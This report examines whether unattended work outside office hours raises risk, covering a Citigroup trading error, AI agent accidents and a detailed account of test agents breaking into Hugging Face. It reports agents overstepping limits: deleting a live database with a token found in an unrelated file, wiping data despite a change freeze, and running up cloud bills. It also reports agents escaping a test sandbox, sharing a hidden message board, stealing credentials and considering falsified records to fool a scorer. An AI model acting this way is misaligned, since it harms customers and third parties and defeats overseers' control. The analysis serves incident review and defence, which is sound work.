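On Monday 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks. Citigroup's controls were also weak.

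The trader checked one field that normally showed the order's value. Its price feed wasn't working, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. At 8:56 a.m., a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked OK on a final window showing the remaining total of about $196 billion.

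| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked by fixed limits in the order system | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically once trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The staff monitoring the order stopped none of it, although automatic controls stopped 94%. Within six seconds, the trading system raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 8:48 a.m. to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. When the market dropped, the covering desk answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause, but didn't connect the fall with Citigroup's own alerts.

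The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's other main financial regulator, adds that another team never saw 226 of 234 suspension alerts because its system had filtered them out. This team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31 a.m., got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had already noticed a strange position in another system at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10.

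Citigroup took just under 14 minutes to respond. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Neither regulator blames the holiday for the error. The FCA considers the main failing to be the lack of a fixed cap on the total value of a basket of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since 2013, and one would have blocked the whole order on any day of the year. The FCA also criticises the monitoring, which British rules on trading algorithms require, but it describes a lasting staff shortage at the usual monitoring desk, where one post had been vacant for a year. The leave that day may have been related to the holiday, but the FCA doesn't make that link.

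The holiday probably made the consequences worse. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticises Citigroup for having no fixed block on trades too far from the expected price, and notes that such blocks are particularly important when liquidity is low, as on public holidays. It is unknown how far the same $1.4 billion of sales would have moved prices on a normal Monday.

### Price limits outside main trading hours

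After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, nobody can trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Circuit breakers also pause the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and close it at 20%.

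These protections operate only in the main session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. New York time, although many US shares trade from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. In the thin book described earlier, a 5% band around $100 would stop the sale after 6,000 shares, at $96. At 7 p.m., with no band, all 10,000 shares would sell and the price would fall to $92.

Brokers generally accept only limit orders outside main hours, which reduces this danger. A limit order states the worst price the customer will take, so a seller who sets it at $98 would sell 4,000 shares in the thin book and keep the rest. This protects the seller only if the limit is sensible, and a mistyped one could still do damage.

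The gap matters more as exchanges extend their hours. In November 2024, the US securities regulator approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours each weekday, and in December 2025 Nasdaq applied for similar hours. The regulator allowed 24X's overnight session only if the market's shared price feeds also ran during those hours. Any overnight price band would need such a feed, but even then, a five-minute average price is unreliable if hardly anyone has traded in that time.

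Futures exchanges already have price limits at night. When the pound crashed in 2016, the Chicago exchange CME paused its sterling futures for ten seconds, then stopped them from trading below a set price, and later halted them for two minutes. Currency trading continued elsewhere. BIS thinks the halts may have made the crash worse, because some automated dealers relied on CME's prices and found it harder to quote without them.

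A price limit also has to work when the data is missing. Citigroup's system had a warning for baskets worth more than $100 million, but without a price it could only report that the value was unavailable, and the trader could override that warning. Refusing the order until someone had confirmed its value would have been a safer default.

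## Accidents caused by agents and software outside working hours

A trader mistyped Citigroup's order, so that accident could only happen while someone was working. Many failures in large software services also start when someone at work changes something, so nights and weekends can be safer for these services.

### Fewer outages when staff stop making changes

The clearest figures are old and come from one company, Facebook. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015), by one of its engineers, looked at when the company's systems missed their internal reliability targets badly enough to set off an alert. Most of these incidents were too small for users to notice. Incidents were much rarer on weekends, although traffic to the site stayed level all week. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees had to write reviews of their colleagues.

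Maurer attributes the drop in incidents to staff making fewer software changes when they are away or busy. Hardware fails at any hour, but Facebook's systems mostly recovered from those failures automatically. The review week is stronger evidence for this explanation than the weekends are, because staff were at work but busy with something else. Unnoticed incidents don't explain the weekend dip, since the alerts were automatic.

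Two quiet weeks could still be luck. Half a year contains 325 possible pairs of weeks, so chance alone was unlikely to produce this exact pair. But Maurer found the explanation after seeing the data, and other weeks would have been just as easy to explain. If six of the 26 weeks had an obvious explanation, such as Thanksgiving or a company event, both quiet weeks would fall among those six by chance about 5% of the time.

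Luu's *Reading postmortems* cites a study by Rabkin and Katz that supports the same conclusion. The study ranks wrong settings as the most common cause of failure and hardware as the least common. This is weaker evidence about timing, because a wrong setting made on a Thursday may not cause a failure until Sunday.

### What changes when agents work overnight

Fewer failures happen on weekends because the people who change systems are mostly off work. An agent that updates code, settings or databases at 3 a.m. could shift failures to hours when few people are available to fix them, even if it makes no more mistakes than the staff do.

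Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, all in office hours, and two of them break something while someone is there to reverse them. An agent then takes over and makes the same 100 changes, with the same two failures, but spreads them evenly around the clock. If the team works 9 to 5 with nobody on call, a failure at a random moment waits 15.2 hours on average for someone to reverse it, as calculated earlier. The total wait rises from almost nothing to about 30 hours a week.

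Engineers have long scheduled risky maintenance at night because fewer customers are affected. That can be a good reason to let an agent do the same, but an engineer doing the maintenance is awake and normally stays until the system works again.

Testing this prediction would require logs that show the hour of each change, whether a person or an agent made it, and whether it broke anything. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. As with the payment errors, the count is hard to interpret without knowing how much work was done at each hour.

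### A database deleted on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), a post by PocketOS's founder, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its backups, which were stored on that volume.

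Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but even that short response gap was far too long to prevent the deletion. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails as drivers arrived to collect cars.

Crane's post dates the deletion to the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, so it happened during working hours. A press report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Sorting accidents by the date in that report would wrongly classify this one as a weekend accident.

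In Crane's account, Railway had gone 30 hours without being able to say whether it could recover the data, and by then customers were working again with large gaps in their records. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) instead reports that systems were offline for more than 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. The disruption therefore lasted most of a weekend but was milder than the headline suggests.

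Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), doesn't mention whether the weekend slowed the recovery. It explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway might have responded faster on a weekday, but one case isn't enough to tell.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window there. For a team that works 9 to 5, that window is still shorter than a weekend. A deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before anyone is back at work. Customers would probably complain about a missing live database before then, but a missing archive might go unnoticed until Monday.

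In a similar accident in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though its user had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

### A cloud bill that grew for a day

In May 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise internet routing, so that it could build an index of the network. The agent left its operator with a $6,531.30 bill from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), an account from inside the DN42 community.

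Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5–10 a month could have done. Most of the bill came from the agent rerunning the setup when it failed, because each attempt started more servers while the earlier ones kept running. There was no spending cap. The operator noticed after about a day and shut the agent down, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

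Cross writes that the charges built up "overnight", but gives no local time. DN42 members were discussing the agent's first message at 8:47 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday 9 May. That time is in the blogger's time zone, which doesn't show where the operator lives, and the spending may have started later. The operator's local time hardly matters here, because a 24-hour run includes a night in any time zone. The term "off-hours" also doesn't fit a hobby well, since the operator may have had more time to watch the agent on a Saturday than on a weekday.

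The bill averages $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, an operator who checked and stopped the agent after one hour would have saved $6,259, or 96% of the bill. Leaving the agent running from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. would have cost about $4,350, and leaving it running over a 64-hour weekend would have cost about $17,400.

The hourly cost probably rose over time, because each failed attempt added servers. If it had risen steadily from zero, the total would have grown with the square of the time, from only $11 after the first hour to about $46,000 after a weekend. A check in the first few hours would then have prevented even more of the spending, although the charges after one hour might not have looked alarming.

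Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn cloud billing runs about a day behind what agents spend. Someone watching only the bill all night would have learned of the problem at about the same time as the operator did. A list of running servers would have shown it much sooner.

Cross describes DN42 members who noticed the heavy traffic and tried unsuccessfully to divert the agent by feeding it nonsense. Cross calls this resistance to shutdown, which seems wrong because the members had no access to the operator's account, and the agent stopped when the person who had access shut it down. Plenty of people were awake and watching, but there was no coverage because none of them had the authority to stop the agent.

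### $50,000 in under an hour

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) and *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) both report a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). A global financial company had an agent reconciling discrepancies in its ledger, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. This ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

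Churchill doesn't name the company or say what time of day the incident happened, so the case can't be counted for or against off-hours risk. Someone or something stopped the loop within the hour, but that doesn't show that it happened during working hours, because a global company may well have people on duty at 3 a.m.

### Fast and slow harm

Together these accidents show when it helps to have a person on duty. Let T be the time the harm takes to run its course if nobody interferes, and G the response gap. If the harm builds up evenly, a person who steps in prevents a share of it equal to

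1 − G/T

as long as G is shorter than T, and none of it otherwise. For the PocketOS deletion, T was nine seconds. Nobody could have read the command in that time, let alone stopped it, so having someone on duty could only help with the recovery. The two spending loops had no natural end. For them, T was as long as the money and the account limits lasted, and the loss was simply the hourly rate multiplied by the response gap.

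| Response gap | PocketOS | DN42 agent, at $272 an hour | Accounting agent, at $50,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Whole database | $45 | $8,300 |
| 1 hour | Whole database | $272 | $50,000 |
| 16 hours (weeknight) | Whole database | $4,350 | $800,000 |
| 64 hours (weekend) | Whole database | $17,400 | $3.2 million |

The lower rows are illustrations. A card limit or a cap at the cloud provider would probably have stopped the accounting agent well before it reached $3.2 million. The agent's real rate was somewhat above $50,000 an hour, because the loop lasted less than an hour.

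A company needs to know how quickly its agents can do damage before it can decide whether on-call cover is good enough. An employee watching the accounting agent could have stopped it in ten minutes and saved over 80% of the money, but an engineer at home who had promised to respond within an hour would not have reduced the loss. The same engineer would have limited the damage from the DN42 agent nearly as well as a night shift.

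Financial losses are also easier to reverse than disruption to a business. AWS waived 71% of the DN42 bill, but no provider can undo the disruption of a morning when a rental counter had no bookings on its screen.

### Repairs that make things worse

All three agents caused damage while trying to get past an error. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume to resolve a credential mismatch, the DN42 agent repeated a failed setup, and the accounting agent kept trying to correct one record. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake, when a person would usually stop and ask for help.

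Some engineers want agents to take over night duty. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company based on it. Agents would answer every alert first, fix what they could, and page a person only for problems they couldn't solve. If it worked, most failures at 3 a.m. would get a response within seconds, and engineers would sleep more.

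Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents well, but worries that an agent may not recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. It could try a repair, make the problem worse and try again. By the time a person joins in, they would have to untangle both the original failure and everything the agent has done since. They might even have to contend with the agent as it keeps making changes. Hochstein's concern comes partly from the unexpected behaviour of agents in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

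The three accidents support only part of this forecast. None of the agents involved was on call, and each case became known because it went wrong, so the accidents can't show how often an agent's repair succeeds. They do show that an agent can turn a small error into a large loss without asking for help. Under Tane's arrangement, the person's response gap would start only when the agent gave up.

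### When every agent asks for help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars held up traffic in San Francisco while they waited for people to answer their requests for help. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 30% of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests arrived in what Waymo calls "a concentrated spike", which created a backlog.

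San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

A remote team can usually look after many cars because they need help at different times. A blackout can overwhelm the team, as a hypothetical fleet of 1,500 cars with ten remote staff shows. Normally, each car needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The staff get 150 requests an hour and can answer 600. In a blackout, each car needs help after every 15 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 600 requests an hour, so each car gets help once every two and a half hours and spends two and a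 quarter of those hours waiting. Doubling the staff would cut the wait to an hour. Removing it would take about 100 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The ratio of remote staff to cars is not public, and Waymo's representatives declined to disclose it at a city hearing in March 2026. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, says some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who took requests one by one might therefore have told a car to go when it had no room to move.

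There is no evidence that the jams were worse because the blackout happened on a Saturday. Waymo may have had fewer staff on duty than on a weekday, but it hasn't given this as a reason, and a blackout during weekday rush hour could have caused worse jams. The incident is relevant to off-hours risk because a team sized for ordinary demand has no spare staff when one failure affects many systems at once, and night teams are usually smaller.

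Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request human checks. It is giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This shortens the queue of requests without adding staff, but it also removes some of the checks, which Waymo introduced out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

A pause that is sensible for one car causes trouble when hundreds pause together, as with the currency dealers' programs in 2016. Office agents would do less harm by waiting, since they wouldn't block ambulances. But if a company's login system failed at 3 a.m. and 200 agents all asked the same on-call engineer for permission to work around it, the engineer might start approving requests without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings.

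## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The July 2026 intrusion that informed Hochstein's forecast is the best-documented case of AI agents doing damage over a weekend. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spent Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July in its production systems. Both companies have published accounts with dates and times, so readers can check how much the weekend timing mattered.

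### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

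Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had shared a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

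The agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal systems, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with its public models or datasets.

### Busiest on a Saturday

Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from its logs. The daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. They add up to 17,613, matching the total in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack. Days are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California in summer.

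| Day | Actions | Actions per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 | Leaving the test environment |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Looking for a way in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data and cleaning up |

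The weekend took up 45% of the period but had 66% of the actions, so its hourly rate was 2.4 times that of the other days. Activity peaked on Saturday, while Sunday had slightly fewer actions per hour than Thursday. Events during the intrusion explain Saturday's peak more simply than a weekend effect does. Wijk and colleagues found that early on Saturday, one agent discovered a way to extract data from Hugging Face. After another agent reproduced it, hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. OpenAI had also launched more agents on Friday and Saturday. Activity fell after many runs ended at the same moment early on Sunday, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

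The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

### No sign that the agents waited

There is no published report so far that the agents chose the weekend. A ransomware crew that prefers weekends would have its attack ready and hold it until then, but these agents had working Hugging Face credentials by 09:41 UTC on Friday and spent the rest of the day trying to get further. According to OpenAI, they prepared their first successful method at 03:12 UTC on Saturday and used it at 04:38, which was 9:38 p.m. on Friday in California.

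The agents could delay an attack when they had a reason to. Early on Monday, they had an attack ready against one of OpenAI's own systems but waited for a signal from another agent, then used it less than six hours later. They waited to coordinate with each other, and the time of day doesn't seem to have mattered.

The agents also showed little interest in whether people were watching. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that considered falsifying their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. An agent that isn't thinking about human reviewers has no reason to wait until they go home. The investigators could have missed an exception, because none of their seven questions concerned timing and most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were read for them by AI agents that were often unreliable.

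Chance is enough to explain the overlap with the weekend. A 108-hour operation that starts at a random time has a 93% chance of overlapping a weekend and a 36% chance of including a whole one. OpenAI had started the first of these runs by Wednesday, and long runs that begin midweek are often still running on Saturday unless someone stops them.

### Fifty-eight hours inside Hugging Face

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. Their last recorded action came 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon UTC, after the security team had cut their access. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording to distinguish these 58 hours from the full four-and-a-half-day campaign.

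Hugging Face has offices in New York and Paris. A team working 9 to 5 with nobody on call would have returned after 56 hours in New York or 50 in Paris, so the actual delay is about what one would expect without weekend cover. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which also points to Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes "any day of the week". This is the best evidence in the case that the weekend made the harm worse, although Hugging Face hasn't published its rota or when someone first looked at an alert.

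Besides the weekend timing, Hugging Face had a problem with its alerts. noze reports that several of the company's security tools picked up signs of the attack, but the system didn't raise the severity of the alerts as it should have, and nobody saw the whole picture while the attack was running. Knightmare (2026), in *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, adds that the tools linked some of the signals but failed to pass them on to the on-call staff.

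A low priority ranking does more damage on a Saturday, because the alert may sit unread until Monday. An analyst working through the less urgent alerts on a Tuesday morning might have opened this one within an hour or two. The day would have mattered much less if the alert had paged someone and they had answered.

The intrusion could have been nearly as bad on an ordinary weeknight. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several in less than 13 hours. A 9-to-5 team is away for 16 hours on a weeknight, so the agents could have gained that access in a single night. They downloaded the source code about 33 hours after their first command, so staff who came back the next morning might have prevented that. The weekend probably added to what the agents copied.

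### OpenAI's weekend alerts

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before and after the attack. All three alerts OpenAI describes came on a weekend, but an earlier warning came on or around a Tuesday.

| Time in California | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around Tuesday 26 May | A team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI reports no stop |
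| Saturday 27 June, hour not published | Alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop |
| Sunday 5 July, by 12:50 p.m. | Alert after an outage; staff find that agents had taken over a software server | Staff take the server offline that day |
| Sunday 19 July, 5:03 a.m. | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff begin stopping runs at 10:37 a.m. |

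If alerts were equally likely on every day, all three would fall on a weekend 2% of the time. Counting the May warning, the chance of at least three out of four falling on a weekend is 7%. These figures overstate the evidence for a weekend pattern, because the alerts concerned related agents and OpenAI selected them for their relevance to this incident. The June alert may also have come on Friday evening in California if OpenAI dated it in UTC. One case can't establish a pattern, which would take a full list of OpenAI's alerts showing when each one arrived and when someone first acted on it.

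A lack of weekend staff can't explain the failed response on 27 June, because the people on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the server as a message board. They still advised letting the run continue, and the agents kept control of the server until 5 July. Between that advice and the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had nine working days to reconsider, not counting the Independence Day holiday on Friday 3 July.

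Acting on what the staff had learned about the message board might have prevented the later attack. Stopping that one run might not have been enough, since the attack came from new runs and used a different route to the internet.

Staff worked quickly on 5 July, although it was a holiday weekend. They opened a security incident at 12:50 p.m. and had a replacement server running by 6:16 p.m. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't then know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. On-call staff had found the board eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the tests on Tuesday 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 5:06 p.m. that day and had a new message board by 9:01 a.m. on Wednesday.

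The May warning is the closest weekday comparison. Agents first used the server to reach outside sites at 11:24 a.m. California time on a Tuesday, and a team noticed such activity around then, but OpenAI didn't connect it with the later alerts either. This suggests that the weekend had little to do with OpenAI's failure to connect the warnings.

OpenAI missed another connection the following week. On Friday 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on Monday 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then, a full working week after the attack ended, that the attackers had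 been its own agents.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday morning

The time of day could have mattered most on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems.

| Time in California | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:03 a.m. | – | Monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 7:43 a.m. | 2 h 40 min | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including keys to security tools |
| 8:59 a.m. | 3 h 56 min | Agents control an underlying server |
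| 9:48 a.m. | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 10:34 a.m. | 5 h 31 min | Agents solve a task that the test had set |
| 10:37 a.m. | 5 h 34 min | Staff begin stopping the runs |

An on-call engineer who stopped the runs within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented every later event in the table. Stopping them after three hours would have been too late to protect the secrets. By the time staff began stopping the runs, some agents had finished the work OpenAI had given them.

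OpenAI hasn't said when someone first opened the alert, so it is unclear whether the early hour caused the delay. Staff may have been asleep until 9 a.m., or they may have started at 5:10 and spent five hours tracing the activity to ExploitGym. The alert only showed unusual use of accounts, and a similar investigation might have taken several hours on a normal workday too.

That Sunday, agents in one run regained administrator access using material that other agents had left behind after breaking into the server on Monday 13 July. OpenAI hadn't found the material during the five working days in between.

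### Authority to stop a run

On 27 June, OpenAI had people on duty who knew roughly what was happening, but it isn't clear that they had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI writes only that they "advised" that stopping it wasn't necessary. The company now plans to clarify who may pause or end an agent's work in such cases, which suggests that the rules were vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI's report for leaving out its employees' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues couldn't fill this gap because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of their investigation.

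The staff may have been free to stop the run but considered it harmless. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so a security specialist could easily have thought the test was working as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first treated even the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later came to see it as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developers didn't want. Someone on call who was looking for misalignment might have worried more about agents secretly passing messages than about the scan.

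Commercial pressure may also have discouraged people from stopping tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. There is no evidence that this pressure influenced the on-call staff in June, and if it did, it would have done so on weekdays too.

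OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The page would have come by 9:38 p.m. on Thursday in California, leaving all of Friday to stop the runs. OpenAI built this monitoring after learning how the attack unfolded, so its estimate may be optimistic. The page would also have helped only if the person who answered it had decided to stop the agents.

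## Whether the off-hours argument holds for AI agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't seem to have picked the weekend, but a criminal attacking a company's agents might. The argument that this makes unattended agents more exposed has four premises:

1. Some attackers choose the hours when the response will be weakest.
2. An agent that works all night can be reached all night, through e-mail, web pages and support tickets.
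3. People respond more slowly off-hours.
4. Harm grows with the response gap.

If all four hold, an agent's exposure to an attacker who chooses the time depends on its worst-covered hour rather than its average one. A team that works 9 to 5 on weekdays with nobody on call would have to plan for the 64-hour wait from Friday evening to Monday morning, not the average wait of 15 hours.

The premises must also hold for the same attacker. The best evidence of deliberate timing comes from ransomware crews, who attack networks. People who attack agents may time their attacks differently.

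### How automated attackers differ

The night-time peak in ransomware reflects human habits. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in the year of cases covered by its 2026 report, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. Kutscher (2026), summarizing Mandiant's investigations in *M-Trends 2026*, also doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

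Attackers have since begun to automate. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen this increase since September. The attackers run software meant for security testing on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. According to the agency, these tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect.

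Intruders were already getting faster. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals' average breakout time, the time from first access to moving onto another system, fell to 29 minutes in 2025 from about 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest took 27 seconds. Sophos found that attackers went after Active Directory 70% faster than the year before.

According to Kutscher's summary, when criminals break in and then pass the access to a second group, such as a ransomware crew, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The people who break in increasingly install the second group's tools at the same time, so the access is ready whenever that group wants it. The second group doesn't necessarily start work right after the hand-off, and having the access ready makes it easier to choose the hour.

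The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes intrusions carried out without human help. The institute, which tests AI models for the British government, had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

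| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median speed, GPT-6 Astra would need a weekend to finish before a 9-to-5 team came back. GPT-6.2 Astra could start at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday and finish at 8:24 the next morning, before the staff arrived. As models get faster, attackers have less need to wait for a weekend.

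The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore a poor guide to attacks on a well-guarded network during the day, but a better guide to attacks at night when nobody is on duty.

OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the public versions would not perform as well. Criminals who use open models don't face those safeguards, but those models are weaker. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open models lagged the best closed ones by six to ten months in its cyber evaluations, and later tests showed smaller gaps. The institute cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

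### Two forecasts of when machines will attack

One forecast is that attacks will spread evenly through the week because machines need no sleep. If an intrusion costs $168 and takes little human effort, the attacker can start it as soon as they find a target. Trying once a day for a week would cost less than $1,200. Waiting for the weekend gives the victim time to fix the flaw, or another criminal time to exploit it first. This forecast fits the NCSC's warning, quoted by Martin, about an attacker that "never needs a break".

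The rate ratio would then be 1, and the average hour would be the right one to plan for.

Attacks may instead stay concentrated at night because the defenders still sleep. Automation makes it easier to choose the hour, since attackers can have an agent prepare the attack and tell it when to begin the damage, without anyone staying up until 2 a.m. Attackers whose tools are easy to detect also have a reason to prefer hours when few people are watching.

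This forecast assumes that people will still be the ones who stop attacks. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A ransomware gang will presumably still want to finish encrypting before anyone interrupts.

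Each forecast may be right about a different part of an attack. Agents can look for a way in at any hour, and attackers gain little by delaying that search. They gain much more by saving the step that staff would notice for off-hours. Sophos' data on human attackers already show this pattern, with a rate ratio of 1.6 for data theft and 3.1 for encryption, and automation could widen the difference.

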